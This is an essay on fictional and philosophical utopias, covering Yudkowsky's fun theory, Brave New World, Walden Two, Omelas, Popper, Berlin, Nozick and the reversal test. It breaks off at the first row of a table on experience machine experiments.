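Once the creature can find nothing better nearby, *V* stops changing and *R* equals the constant *c*. If *c* is negative, the creature gets bored and looks for something better, even if things get worse first. Programmers use a similar technique, called simulated annealing, to stop a search from settling on a poor solution. Editing out boredom means raising *c*, which makes the creature feel happy where it is but doesn't raise *V*. The post's author therefore thinks that removing boredom would serve our feelings but not our well-being.

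This explains the purpose of boredom well but is less convincing about well-being. Someone with a huge number of possible futures can still be miserable, and Yudkowsky's rules about harmful options imply that having fewer options can be better. The original proposer replied that people could wait until they fully understood the consequences. If growth eventually slowed to almost nothing, they might reasonably prefer to enjoy what they had. Another reader thought the whole operation was excessive because unrestricted internet access usually prevents boredom.

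Yudkowsky allows changes to the mind, but he would try changing the surroundings first, and he prefers small mental changes to large ones. His post *Changing Emotions* (2009) shows how many problems the short phrase "change sex" hides if the mind has to be altered to match. The phrase "remove boredom" could hide problems too. A person without boredom might also lose the restlessness that gets people out of bad jobs and bad marriages, and would find it hard to notice the loss.

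### Good lives or good fiction?

Yudkowsky addressed the laws to "the would-be author or futurist", but authors and futurists need different advice. He sometimes acknowledges this, as when he says that a society might one day give people new emotions so that they don't mind having greater minds around them, but a novelist has to write for readers with the emotions they already have. Elsewhere he doesn't separate the two. He says that gods who take over the main character's role are undesirable in fiction "and probably in real life", and his argument about Narnia starts from a problem with a plot.

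One of Alicorn's commenters thought that what works in fiction has nothing to do with what works in reality. The commenter's example was that a third world war is a good way to resolve an international conflict in a story, while real conflicts are better resolved by months of trade talks about a boring legal document. The commenter added that people in a real utopia would want to spend hundreds of hours watching videos of kittens, which no published utopia had ever included.

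Some of the rules would matter more to residents than to readers. A drug that ruins anyone who tries it once could give a novel an excellent plot, but residents would be much better off if nobody offered it to them. They may also find it pleasant to compare themselves with fifty neighbours instead of several billion strangers, but that does little for a story.

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky advises imagining a world that would shock you. This advice is more useful to authors than to people planning a real world, because anyone who grew up in such a world would find it normal. Alicorn agrees that the exercise is interesting but says that nobody builds houses to be shocking, and she is glad that her own plumbing is in the bathrooms and not on the roof.

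Challenge, novelty and lasting consequences are harder to judge. They would improve almost any story, so readers who like them on the page can't easily tell whether they would also want them every day for centuries. Yudkowsky draws on psychology for the rules about choice and adaptation, but his evidence that people need to be needed is mostly that he would need it himself and expects readers to agree.

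### Rules that conflict

Someone who accepts every rule may still be unable to follow them all at once. Yudkowsky leaves their "simultaneous solution" as "an exercise to the reader". He wants people to plan their own futures and also be surprised by them, which seems manageable, since a person can plan a career and still be surprised by an invention. But he also wants people to become more intelligent without overshadowing one another, which is difficult if they learn at different speeds.

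The hardest conflict between Yudkowsky's rules is about help. In Bostrom's solved world, a machine could offer people any knowledge instantly, and Udell, in *David Udell's Shortform*, thinks that anyone who still studied in order to learn would just be a masochist. Yudkowsky's rules imply that somebody would have to withdraw the offer, because a challenge feels less real when there is an easy way round it, even if people refuse to take it. But he also says that people shouldn't be the pawns of more powerful beings who arrange their lives for them.

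His solution is to put all the effort into choosing good rules at the start, then let the world run by them. The rules would be stable and the same for everyone, and nobody would interfere with individual lives. People plan around gravity without feeling bullied by it, and perhaps they could plan around a missing machine in the same way. Alicorn objects that nobody chose gravity. Someone who knows that the machine could exist, and that its absence is a decision, may resent that decision as Alicorn resented busywork at school. The first generation would probably feel this more strongly than people who had never seen the machine.

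Piet would certainly feel it, since he has lost his boat so that Ana can have a meaningful hobby. Alicorn's point about hunter-gatherers suggests a better arrangement, in which Ana builds a boat for him. He could sail without learning carpentry, and she would have a neighbour who needed what she made, as long as the machine stayed off.

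## Why do perfect worlds look sinister?

Piet's happiness depends on somebody keeping a machine switched off, and many readers would want to know who controls the switch. When everybody in a described utopia is content, readers often look for whoever arranged it and suspect them of coercion. Sometimes the author has put coercion in the book, but at other times readers infer it from a cheerful description that doesn't mention any.

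### How *Brave New World* makes people happy

*Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) describes a World State that has eliminated war, poverty and most of the miseries of old age. Nearly everybody is happy, and the early chapters explain how the state keeps them that way.

In the World State of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, nobody has parents. Technicians fertilise eggs in a hatchery and grow the embryos in bottles. The state sorts them into five castes, from the clever Alphas down to the Epsilons, who do the simplest work. In the lower castes, a procedure called Bokanovsky's Process makes one egg divide into as many as 96 identical twins, enough to staff a small factory. The technicians give these embryos less oxygen, which stunts their brains. They also pair cold with painful X-rays for embryos who will work in the tropics, so that these future miners and steel workers will dread the cold.

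The conditioning continues after birth. Eight-month-old babies from the Delta caste crawl happily towards roses and picture books. The head nurse then presses one lever to set off sirens and another to send an electric shock through the floor. After two hundred lessons, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The state fears that books could undo their conditioning, and it objects that a love of flowers "keeps no factories busy". Older children learn in their sleep. A voice under the pillow tells young Betas how glad they are to be Betas, since Alphas work too hard and Gammas are stupid. They hear this 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months, which comes to roughly 47,000 times.

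If adults still feel bad, they take soma, a drug that gives them a break from their troubles. They must also have a monthly Violent Passion Surrogate, which floods the body with adrenalin to give them the physical benefits of fear and rage without any danger. The director of the hatchery says the secret of happiness is "liking what you've got to do".

### Mond and the Savage

John, whom the Londoners call the Savage, grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with a volume of Shakespeare. He hates London. Near the end of the novel he argues about it with Mustapha Mond, one of the ten men who control the world. Mond has read the forbidden books. He was once a gifted physicist who did illegal research, and he gave up science for power rather than go into exile.

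Mond argues that truth, beauty and freedom were no use to people when anthrax bombs were going off all around them in the Nine Years' War, and that people now are safe and well and get what they want. He admits that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", the films that have replaced it. But he says that happiness always looks squalid beside the compensations for misery, because being content "has none of the glamour of a good fight against misfortune". Yudkowsky made much the same point about stories, and it should worry any reader who dislikes Mond's London mainly because it has no tragedies. When the Savage claims the right to be unhappy, Mond lists what comes with it, including cancer, hunger and typhoid.

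The Savage claims them all. His reply is famous but isn't a good argument, since people can have poetry without typhoid. His better argument is about Edmund, the villain of *King Lear*, who dies of a wound. Mond says that nowadays Edmund would be sitting in a comfortable chair with his arm round a girl. The Savage asks whether that Edmund hasn't been punished just as heavily, because his pleasures have degraded him. Mond asks what they have degraded him from, since he is a perfect citizen by his society's standards. The Savage replies, quoting Shakespeare, that a thing's value doesn't depend only on what somebody wants. It is hard to say what the contented Edmund is missing unless the Savage is right about this. If he is, a person can be badly off without feeling it, and no amount of contentment in London would settle the argument.

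The Savage's behaviour supports his case better than most of his speeches do. He moves to an empty lighthouse in Surrey and starts making a bow. After weeks of pressing switches in London, he is delighted to be doing something that takes skill and patience, and he catches himself singing, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's rule about living by your own strength. But he is not a reliable judge of other people's happiness, because he is so ashamed of having enjoyed himself that he makes himself sick with mustard and water and whips himself until he bleeds.

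Mond also appeals to experiments. The Controllers once gave Cyprus to 22,000 Alphas to run. Nobody would do the low-grade jobs, and within six years a civil war had killed 19,000 of them. In Ireland, the Controllers cut the working day to four hours, and the Irish became restless and took more soma. Mond concludes that a stable society needs Epsilons and that workers are better off without more leisure. But the Alphas had been conditioned only for Alpha work, and the Irish had grown up in a society that teaches people to hate solitude and prefer expensive amusements. The results show how people behave after this upbringing, but Mond treats them as facts about human beings.

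The novel also gives the Savage very little choice. In a later foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley called this its most serious defect, because the Savage can have only "an insane life in Utopia" or a primitive life in an Indian village that is hardly less strange. Huxley later tried to describe something better in *Island*. Morton thinks the dilemma follows from assumptions Huxley shared with Wells, including that human nature never changes, that a stable society must condition each person for one job, and that happiness means fitting that job perfectly. Anybody who accepts all this has to choose between Mond's world and barbarism, and Morton thinks most of us would side with the Savage. Writing in 1952, when Stalin was still alive, Morton thought socialist countries were disproving these assumptions every day. That example is less convincing now, but his point that the dilemma follows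 from the assumptions doesn't depend on it.

### Can engineered happiness be worth having?

David Pearce, who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, wrote an essay against *Brave New World*. In its section *Things Go Wrong*, he says that calling a society of scientifically engineered bliss inherently wrong "rests on obscure metaphysics as well as questionable ethics". The novel's Savage demands sin along with poetry and danger, but Pearce would leave the idea of sin to medieval theologians.

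Pearce also argues that Huxley's characters aren't very happy. Bernard Marx is always discontented, Helmholtz Watson knows he is wasting his talent on propaganda, and crowds fly out for the fun of watching the Savage suffer. On this view, the novel attacks a second-rate society, not happiness. Pearce proposes something quite different from soma. People would still feel better at some times than at others, but their worst moods would be better than our best ones. Something painless would replace discontent in prompting people to change what is wrong. He expects such people to be livelier than we are, so their society would be less likely to stand still.

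McCormick, in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, replies that we should look at how people actually use such technologies, and who can afford them, before dismissing Huxley. Pearce expects prices to fall quickly, as the price of reading a person's genes has. That would answer the complaint about cost, but somebody like Mond could still control the technology.

It would also be hard to tell whether the engineering had given people good lives. When people say they like their lives, this is normally some evidence that their lives are good, because they would be more likely to complain if they weren't. Suppose 90% of people with good lives say they are content, and only 30% of people with bad lives do. Then hearing that someone is content triples the odds that their life is good. Now suppose a hatchery has conditioned everyone to be content with whatever job the state has planned, so that 99%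 say they are content whether their lives are good or bad. Hearing that someone is content then leaves the odds unchanged. The hatchery's director boasts that even the part of the mind that "judges and desires and decides" consists of the state's suggestions, so an Epsilon who says he likes sewage work is mostly repeating what the state taught him.

This doesn't show that Epsilons have bad lives. It also has less force for anyone who thinks pleasant feelings are what make a life good, since for them the Epsilons' contentment, if genuine, is the good itself, not just a sign of it. And every upbringing shapes what people want. Mond says that each of us "goes through life inside a bottle", and that Alphas just have larger ones.

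But some contentment would survive if people learned where it came from and tried the alternatives, and some wouldn't. The World State evidently doubts that its citizens' contentment would, since it keeps the Bible in a safe and makes sure people are almost never alone. Mond has seen the alternatives and still defends the system, but he is one of its rulers. Pearce's people might do better on this test than Huxley's if they could still notice when something was wrong and act on it.

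### Skinner's utopia and Huxley's warning

B. F. Skinner published *Walden Two* 16 years after *Brave New World*, and he meant it as a serious picture of the good life. According to *Introduction to B. F. Skinner*, many readers couldn't tell his community apart from Huxley's dystopia. The two share some striking features but differ in important ways.

| Feature | *Brave New World* | *Walden Two* |
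|---|---|---|
| Size | Nearly the whole planet | About a thousand people |
| Birth | Embryos in bottles, five castes | Ordinary births, no castes |
| Childhood | State nurseries, electric shocks, lessons during sleep | Communal nurseries, rewards, small doses of frustration |
| Work | Seven and a half hours a day for the lower castes, no choice of job | About four hours a day, free choice of job |
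| Bad feelings | Soma | Training in self-control, and counsellors |
| Government | Ten Controllers | A few Planners, whom the members don't elect |
| New ideas | The Controllers suppress most of them | Managers test them and keep what works |
| Leaving | Misfits go into exile on islands | Members can go when they like |

Skinner and Huxley differ most over change. Huxley's Mond says that every change is "a menace to stability". The members of Skinner's community in *Walden Two* look at "every habit and custom with an eye to possible improvement", a line that *Potential Contributions of Behavior Analysis to Research on Pro-environmental Behavior* quotes with approval. Frazier, the community's founder, complains that societies have always taken their rules of conduct from revelation and never from experiment. He wants to find out what behaviour is best for the group, and then how to induce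 people to behave that way.

The way Frazier's staff teach young children self-control alarms people. They give the children lollipops that they mustn't lick until the afternoon, coated with powdered sugar to show whether they have cheated. Older children, tired and hungry after a walk, have to stand in front of bowls of hot soup for five minutes before eating. This is far milder than electrocuting babies, and many parents have done something similar. But the children are too young to agree to it, and the adults are using it to shape the attitudes by which the children will later judge the community. The evidence problem therefore arises at Walden Two as well, although people raised there can read what they like and move away once they grow up.

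*Life* magazine called B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* "a travesty of the good life", and the critic Joseph Wood Krutch called it an "ignoble utopia" whose people resembled the contented inmates of an institution. *Time*'s 1971 article *Skinner's Utopia* opens with a confession by Frazier, the community's founder, that he has had only one idea in his life, "the idea of having my own way". Frazier remembers wanting to shout at the subjects of his experiments when they didn't behave as he had predicted. The article adds that he adopts the posture of Christ on the cross and remarks on "a curious similarity" between himself and God. Skinner told the magazine that he wrote the novel partly as therapy, to reconcile two sides of himself, represented by Frazier and a visiting professor called Burris.

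By 1971 the attacks were mostly on Skinner's psychology. According to Time, the historian Peter Gay wrote of its "half-deliberate cruelty". The magazine itself asked who would decide what counts as a reward once somebody could manipulate everything. *Of Mice and Men* (1972), a hostile review of Skinner's next book on the subject, still calls *Walden Two* "an important statement on utopias". According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, some people condemned Skinner as a totalitarian while others praised him for wanting a tightly managed society. In 1967 a group of readers founded Twin Oaks, a commune in Virginia modelled on the novel. It kept Skinner's system of work credits long after most members had lost interest in his psychology.

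Walden Two reminded Karnofsky of Huxley's novel too. He also compares it to *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Ken Kesey's novel about a mental hospital, even though the summary he read doesn't mention the lollipops. The lack of visible force makes it worse for him, because he imagines that if everybody followed the code without police, he and his friends wouldn't know what was enforcing it, only that people seemed scared to challenge it.

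### What readers infer from a happy crowd

Part of Karnofsky's reaction comes from reading a description of some people's daily life as a description of everyone's. An account of one family's Sunday in Copenhagen would also sound oppressive if readers took it as the rule for all Danes. That inference is a mistake when an author has described only a few people, but some books explicitly describe uniformity. *Brave New World* has 96 identical twins at 96 identical machines, and Walden Two has a code that applies to every member.

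Readers are also suspicious of general agreement. People in real towns disagree even about small matters, so a thousand people all accepting an odd rule, such as never thanking anyone, needs some explanation. They may have been forced to agree, or people who disagree may not have joined. Monks, for example, agree about a great deal because people who dislike monasteries don't join them. This kind of selection explains agreement among the founders of Skinner's Walden Two quite well, but not among their children, who never chose to live there. Skinner also gives readers good reason for suspicion by limiting how members can object to a rule in the community's code. They may take their evidence to the Managers and appeal to the Planners, but they may not argue about it with other members, so a visitor would hear very little disagreement even if there were plenty.

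When people are shown great happiness, they look for hidden suffering behind it. *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (Le Guin, 1973) provokes this reaction in readers and then confronts them with it. Omelas is a city by the sea, celebrating its summer festival, with no king, slaves or secret police. The narrator worries that it sounds "goody-goody" and invites readers to add whatever would help, such as trains, beer or an orgy, but also mildly blames them for "considering happiness as something rather stupid". The narrator then asks whether they believe in the city and its joy, assumes that they don't, and reveals that the city's happiness depends on the misery of a child locked in a basement.

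In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas," a child of nearly ten sits alone in a dark cellar under the city, starving and covered in sores. Everyone in Omelas knows about the child. Their friendships, their children's health and even their good weather depend on the child's misery, and a single kind word to the child would end all of this. After describing the child, the narrator asks whether the reader now finds the people of Omelas more credible.

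The child in the cellar ought to make Omelas harder to believe in, because Le Guin never explains how a child's suffering could improve the weather. A city that is simply well run would need no such law of nature. If readers still find the version with the child more convincing, they must expect that happiness always requires someone to suffer. That expectation is reasonable, since Athens had slaves and so did the plantations that grew Europe's sugar. But some large improvements have required no victim. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980, after the disease had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone.

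Most people in Omelas come to accept the bargain, though a few leave alone and never return. Le Guin took the idea from William James, who thought we would all find it hideous to accept the happiness of millions if it depended on one lost soul's torment.

The novelist N. K. Jemisin wrote a reply, *The Ones Who Stay and Fight*, published in Lightspeed. Her city, Um-Helat, is as joyful as Omelas, and her narrator promises that it is "no awkward dystopia, where all are forced to conform". On the day when children wear wings, anyone who doesn't want wings goes without. The narrator imagines the reader getting furious and wonders whether some part of the reader "needs unhappiness and injustice". The narrator then describes how the city's social workers kill a man in front of his daughter because he has been listening to broadcasts from our world and spreading the idea that some people matter less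 than others. The narrator asks whether this "harsh enforcement" adds enough realism.

Jemisin's question is fair, but the answer for Um-Helat differs from the one for Omelas. Enforcement is a mechanism readers can understand, so they have good reason to find Um-Helat more believable. They also have good reason to call it sinister, because a city that executes people for spreading foreign ideas has a real defect, however kind its citizens otherwise are to one another.

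### Dostoevsky, Popper and Berlin

Fyodor Dostoevsky had used a bargain like the one in Omelas in *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), in which Ivan asks his brother whether he would build a happy world on the torture of one child. Earlier, in *Notes from Underground* (1864), he had attacked Nikolai Chernyshevsky's utopia, which had no victim. Chernyshevsky's heroine dreams of people living and working together in a vast palace of iron and glass, like the Crystal Palace in London.

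The narrator of *Notes from Underground*, a bitter retired clerk, thinks people want above all to choose for themselves, even if they choose something stupid. He says the reformers overlook this when they expect people to act in their own interests once science has shown them what those interests are. A man given every comfort, he says, will smash it just to prove that he is not a piano key for the laws of nature to play. He dislikes the crystal palace because nobody could stick out their tongue at it, even in secret.

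Dostoevsky's clerk identifies a real difficulty for any society that claims to have settled every question. Some of its people will break the settlement unless the society gets rid of their wilfulness, which would take something like Huxley's hatchery. A utopia can avoid this choice by leaving people plenty to decide, including how to be foolish. Dostoevsky doesn't offer the clerk as a model, though. The man refuses to see a doctor about his liver out of spite, and most of us accept clean water and vaccines without feeling like piano keys.

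The clerk objects to the society as described. He would hate it even if it had arrived peacefully and worked perfectly. The philosopher Karl Popper, by contrast, objected to the attempt to build one. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted "piecemeal" reformers, who look for the worst evils and try to remove them, with "Utopian" engineers, who draw up a plan for the whole society and then carry it out. He thought utopian engineering would go wrong for several connected reasons:

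- People disagree about the ideal society, and no scientific method can settle the disagreement, so the planners have to impose their own ideal.
- Rebuilding takes a long time and hurts many people. The planners learn to ignore complaints, including the ones that would have told them about their mistakes.
- Those who finish the job may no longer share the ideals of those who began it, so the early sacrifices may turn out to have been for nothing.
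- When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.

None of this implies that the planned society would be unpleasant. A reader could long to live there and still agree with Popper that trying to reach it would be a disaster. Walden Two avoids some of his criticisms because its thousand members are volunteers and it changes its customs a few at a time, but its rule against discussing the code makes complaints easy to miss.

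Karnofsky doubts that the danger is unique to utopia, since people also hold strong views about what the law should allow today, and many of them think the end justifies the means. That is true, but Popper could reply that a bad tax does its damage within a few years, while voters can still trace the damage to the tax and repeal it. Planners working toward a distant ideal can always explain the damage by saying that the ideal hasn't arrived yet.

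In essays such as *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued that some of the things people rightly value conflict. Complete liberty for the strong puts the weak in their power, strict justice leaves no room for mercy, and careful planning reduces spontaneity. If so, a society that fully realises every good is logically impossible. Berlin also warned that someone who believes in a final, perfect solution may think no sacrifice is too great for it, and that the sacrifices never end because the solution can't be reached.

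Berlin's argument gives readers a better reason to look for a hidden sacrifice than the one in Omelas. If a book shows a society with perfect freedom, equality and order, something must be missing from the account. But the argument applies to perfect societies, and a utopia only has to be far better than the reader's own. It also doesn't establish which goods conflict. Mond sounds like Berlin when he says that people have to choose between happiness and high art, but plenty of people with comfortable lives have wept at *Othello*.

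### Nozick's many utopias

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single way of life could be best for everyone. He asked readers to imagine one society that would suit people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Gandhi and the baseball player Yogi Berra. He concluded that utopia would be a framework, or meta-utopia, in which people could try out many utopias by choosing among communities or founding new ones.

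Nozick reached this conclusion through a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like and live in it, but everyone you put there can also create a world and move to it. If you make yourself an emperor and exploit your subjects, they will leave and create a world without an emperor. A world lasts only if none of its people can think of another lasting world they would prefer. So nobody can take more out of a community than their presence is worth to the others, because the others would be better off leaving without them.

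Real people can't create worlds, but Nozick thought a minimal state could provide something similar. It would protect people from violence, theft and fraud, enforce contracts, and otherwise leave communities alone, however strict they were. Walden Two, a monastery or a commune with no private property would all be legal, as long as nobody had to join.

This is a good reply to the complaint about uniformity. A description of daily life in one community no longer suggests that everyone lives that way, since another community down the road does things differently. Of the utopias Karnofsky tested on people, the one that scored best resembled Nozick's. But having many communities isn't enough, since *Brave New World* has a version of this too. Mond sends misfits to islands, where he says they will meet the most interesting people in the world, and he lets Helmholtz choose one with bad weather.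 When the Savage asks to go too, Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment. People who need to leave must be able to do so without permission, and three kinds of case make that difficult.

Nozick admitted that children pose a hard problem, because they don't choose the community they grow up in. He thought they should somehow learn about the alternatives, but saw that some parents would regard keeping them ignorant as essential to their way of life. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents send their children to school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the children themselves might want to be pianists or astronauts. If Nozick's framework requires every school to teach about other ways of life, it rules out some of the communities it was supposed to permit. If it doesn't, a community could raise children who would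 never think of leaving, and their staying would be as little evidence of a good life as an Epsilon's contentment in Brave New World. The child in Omelas is in the worst position, because everyone else in the city is free to leave.

Adults may find it too hard to leave a community. In Nozick's thought experiment they can leave without losing anything, but in practice they may lose their home, their friends and the only trade they know. The Hutterites, a Christian group, own all their property in common. When a colony in Manitoba expelled some members for joining another church, the expelled members asked for a share of its assets, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing. They had agreed to those terms, but someone with no savings at 50 is hardly choosing freely among communities. Nozick's framework could require each community to pay people who leave,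 but the payments could bankrupt a small commune after a quarrel, and a group that believed in owning everything in common would have to keep private accounts.

Communities can also harm one another. If one of them poisons a river or breeds a dangerous virus, its neighbours can't solve the problem by moving. Nozick expected some central authority to settle such disputes, but communities will disagree about what counts as harm. The social workers of Um-Helat regard an idea from abroad as an infection, while most of us would call spreading it free speech. Vegetarians may think that the farmers next door are committing an atrocity against their pigs, which can't leave for another community. Somebody has to decide these cases for everyone, and a reader who distrusted the Planners of Walden Two will want to know who.

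## Would a better world repel us because it is unfamiliar?

A utopia could be free and fair, with plenty to do, and a reader might still recoil from it because life there would be strange. Yudkowsky thinks we should expect this of any future that goes really well. If he is right, a reader's discomfort is weak evidence of whether a described world is good. But people are often right to dislike something new and to be wary of what they can't judge.

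### Franklin's shock

Yudkowsky's time-travelling Benjamin Franklin must adjust to more than two centuries of change, but even a few decades can be jarring. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky finds films from the 1940s and 1950s more alien than modern films set in other universes, because a man in a 1950 film may slap a woman. In the sixteenth century, people set cats on fire for entertainment. Since the past disturbs us this much, he thinks our world would disturb people from the past, and a good future would disturb us.

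He means that the good results would themselves be disturbing, not that every utopia has a dark secret or that good ends need evil means. Franklin, for example, might be appalled to find women running governments, which most of us consider an improvement.

However, Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non sequiturs. Most possible changes would make things worse, so very few of the changes that would disturb us are improvements, and our shock doesn't help us identify them.

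He tried the idea in fiction. His serious proposals for the future had been "sober and safe and sane", so he invented a world where he would feel out of place, adding any idea that offended him but was arguably good. This world has no textbooks, and people don't discuss science in public, for the same reason that you don't tell a friend how a film ends. To his surprise, he found it seductive and began to wonder whether we should get rid of textbooks. He also began to suspect that his older, safer visions were designed to sound like good news to people living in constant danger, and would not suit less frightened people as well.

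His dislike wore off as he got used to the idea, as we would expect if unfamiliarity was the cause. But he is one person, and he had invented the world himself. He suspects that a world that fits one person too well is a trap for that person. When he tried to repeat the exercise, he couldn't come up with anything as shocking.

### Weirdtopia

Yudkowsky turned this exercise into a method in his next post, *Building Weirdtopia*. He observes that utopias and dystopias both confirm the moral opinions you started with. A libertarian reads about a free-market paradise or a nightmare of regulation and in either case concludes, "Guess I was right all along." A weirdtopia is arguably better than our world but confirms neither our hopes nor our fears.

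His worked example is about the public understanding of science:

- **Utopia:** Everyone over the age of nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics, and the public treats great scientists like rock stars.
- **Dystopia:** People find science boring and possibly treasonous, and the government bans stem cell research.
- **Weirdtopia:** Scientists keep their discoveries secret so as not to spoil them for others. People join research groups through frightening initiation rituals. Someone you meet may know only very basic science but will have made a revolutionary discovery personally, as you have, and you can't compare notes.

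Although the secrecy is partly a joke, it solves a problem from fun theory. A discovery can thrill only people who don't already know it, so a society that hides its answers leaves more for people to discover. But many patients would die if their doctors had to rediscover antibiotics.

Yudkowsky adds that our moral opinions aren't all wrong, and that it is sometimes better to be right than to be original. He left other weirdtopias for readers to fill in, and their answers suggest that it is much easier to invent a strange world than a better one. One commenter proposed choosing a president at random each year without telling the person. Officials would follow the president around, write down anything that sounded like a decree, and put it into effect when the year ended. It's hard to see how this would make anyone better off.

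### Have our values improved or only changed?

Yudkowsky's argument about Franklin holds only if we are right where we disagree with Franklin. If values have changed since Franklin's time without improving, his horror at our world is no more mistaken than our horror at his.

We can't settle this by pointing out that history has moved towards what we believe, because it would look that way even if values had drifted at random. Suppose moral opinion moves one step left or right each decade, decided by a coin toss. The typical distance between opinions *n* decades apart is the square root of *n* steps, so opinions would typically be about five steps from ours 250 years ago, three steps a century ago, and one step a decade ago. People in any century would look back and see opinion approaching their own views, which they would take to be the truth. Yudkowsky himself has written that we see history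 as a series of changes away from "absurd conditions" and toward "normal conditions".

Some of the changes since Franklin's time pass a stricter test, because he would have approved of them by his own standards. His son Francis died of smallpox at four, and Franklin would hardly have needed modern values to welcome the end of the disease. On slavery, he moved towards the modern view within his own lifetime. He owned slaves, and his newspaper printed advertisements for selling them, but by 1787 he was president of an abolition society in Pennsylvania. He changed his mind partly by listening to arguments and visiting a school for black children, which is better evidence of improvement than the fact that we agree with his later view.

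He would also be shocked by things we shouldn't defend, and a visitor from the past can notice wrongs that residents no longer see. Nuclear weapons would presumably frighten him, as they do us when we think about them. He was a vegetarian for a time in his youth, so a modern chicken farm might disgust him.

Modern readers have the same problem with old utopias. Thomas More's *Utopia* has slaves, who work in chains. Some are Utopians who committed serious crimes, and others are foreigners who faced execution at home until Utopian merchants bought them cheaply or got them for nothing. The Utopians also enslave soldiers they capture in battle, though the children of slaves are free. Poor labourers from neighbouring countries can volunteer for slavery and go home when they like. Citizens need a permit to travel to another city, and anyone caught twice without one becomes a slave. The punishment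 for adultery is slavery for a first offence and death for a second. Discussing public affairs outside the official assemblies is also punishable by death.

Some of this probably sounded humane in 1516. English courts hanged people for theft, and the traveller who describes Utopia argues that this is unjust and that thieves should work instead. A Catholic reader of the time might have been shocked that Utopia tolerates many religions, lets unhappy couples divorce by mutual consent, and allows people with painful, incurable illnesses to choose death. Many readers today would find those customs among the most attractive things about the island and the slavery hideous. Scholars disagree about which of the customs More himself approved of, and he later supported burning heretics.

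Over five hundred years, readers have therefore almost swapped the parts of the book they find repellent and the parts they accept. But modern readers object to Utopia's slavery because they know a great deal about slavery, not because it is unfamiliar. A dislike that depends on a reader's century may still be a response to a real defect, so we can't dismiss a bad reaction to a future society just because its citizens would be used to it.

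### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have a test for the kind of objection Yudkowsky worries about. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for something because it is how things are now. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their unreliable service and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

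The reversal test applies when somebody objects to increasing or decreasing a quantity. You ask whether they would like to change it in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present amount is better than both a little more and a little less. Most quantities can take a wide range of values, few of which are better than the ones on either side, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present value were one of them. People who can't explain it may simply be attached to the way things are.

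Bostrom and Ord applied this to raising human intelligence, but it also applies to the complaint that utopias lack conflict. Suppose a reader says that life would be flat with half as many quarrels, rivalries and feuds. If the same reader wouldn't like twice as many either, they think the world now contains about the right amount. The fact that friends grow close through difficulties is a reason for having some conflict, but not for having exactly this much. The amount also varies between places and over time. Historians estimate that murder rates in western Europe have fallen at least tenfold since the late Middle Ages, and hardly anybody wants to return to the earlier rates.

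Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes meet this challenge, for example by showing that evolution has fitted us to the present amount, as it has probably fitted the size of the heart to the size of the body. This argument works poorly for conflict, because we no longer live in small bands on the savanna, and evolution selects for having descendants rather than for being happy.

Transition costs can be a better reason than unfamiliarity to resist a change. The United States might reasonably keep its feet and pounds, even though metric units are superior, because switching would be expensive. A more peaceful society would have to find new work for a lot of soldiers and divorce lawyers. But it would only have to make this transition once, while the benefits could last for centuries.

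Risk can also justify keeping the society we have, but only if expected losses are greater than expected gains. Suppose a calmer society has a 90% chance of being 10 points better than ours and a 10% chance of being 200 points worse, perhaps because people stop protesting against injustice. The expected change is 9 − 20 = −11, so refusing the change would be sensible, even though the calmer society would probably be better.

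Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which separates dislike of the destination from the difficulty of getting there. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will end up more intelligent than before unless someone puts it back. Nobody would want to put it back, so higher intelligence can't have been bad in itself. To apply the test to conflict, imagine that a new kind of pollen makes everyone irritable and a permanent treatment keeps quarrels at their old level. If the pollen then died out and people became unusually good-tempered, presumably nobody would scatter more of it.

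Most readers would leave the pollen alone, but they could still dislike utopias. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. A reader who thinks the best amount of conflict is a third of what we have now would welcome a somewhat gentler world and reject one with no conflict, without any bias towards the present. Many described utopias have almost no conflict.

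### Would you leave the experience machine?

Experiments based on a thought experiment by Robert Nozick measure more directly how strongly people prefer a familiar life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really floating in a tank with electrodes in your brain. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel. But people might refuse because plugging in means giving up the only life they know.

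Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, reversed the choice. He asked undergraduates whether they would want to leave if a stranger told them they had been in an experience machine all along. He told some of them nothing about their real life. He told others that they were really in a maximum security prison, or were really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results.

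In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers tried to write a neutral version of the experience machine scenario. He asked students what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's best times were in the machine, and he must now choose between the two for good. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland kept Boris but made the two lives equally happy.

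In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) went back to asking people about themselves. In the first version, they could enter a machine and live a far more enjoyable life, free of illness, among simulated versions of the people they loved. In the second, all their family and friends had also already moved into machines of their own.

| Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
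| Nozick's original case | 79 students | 16% |
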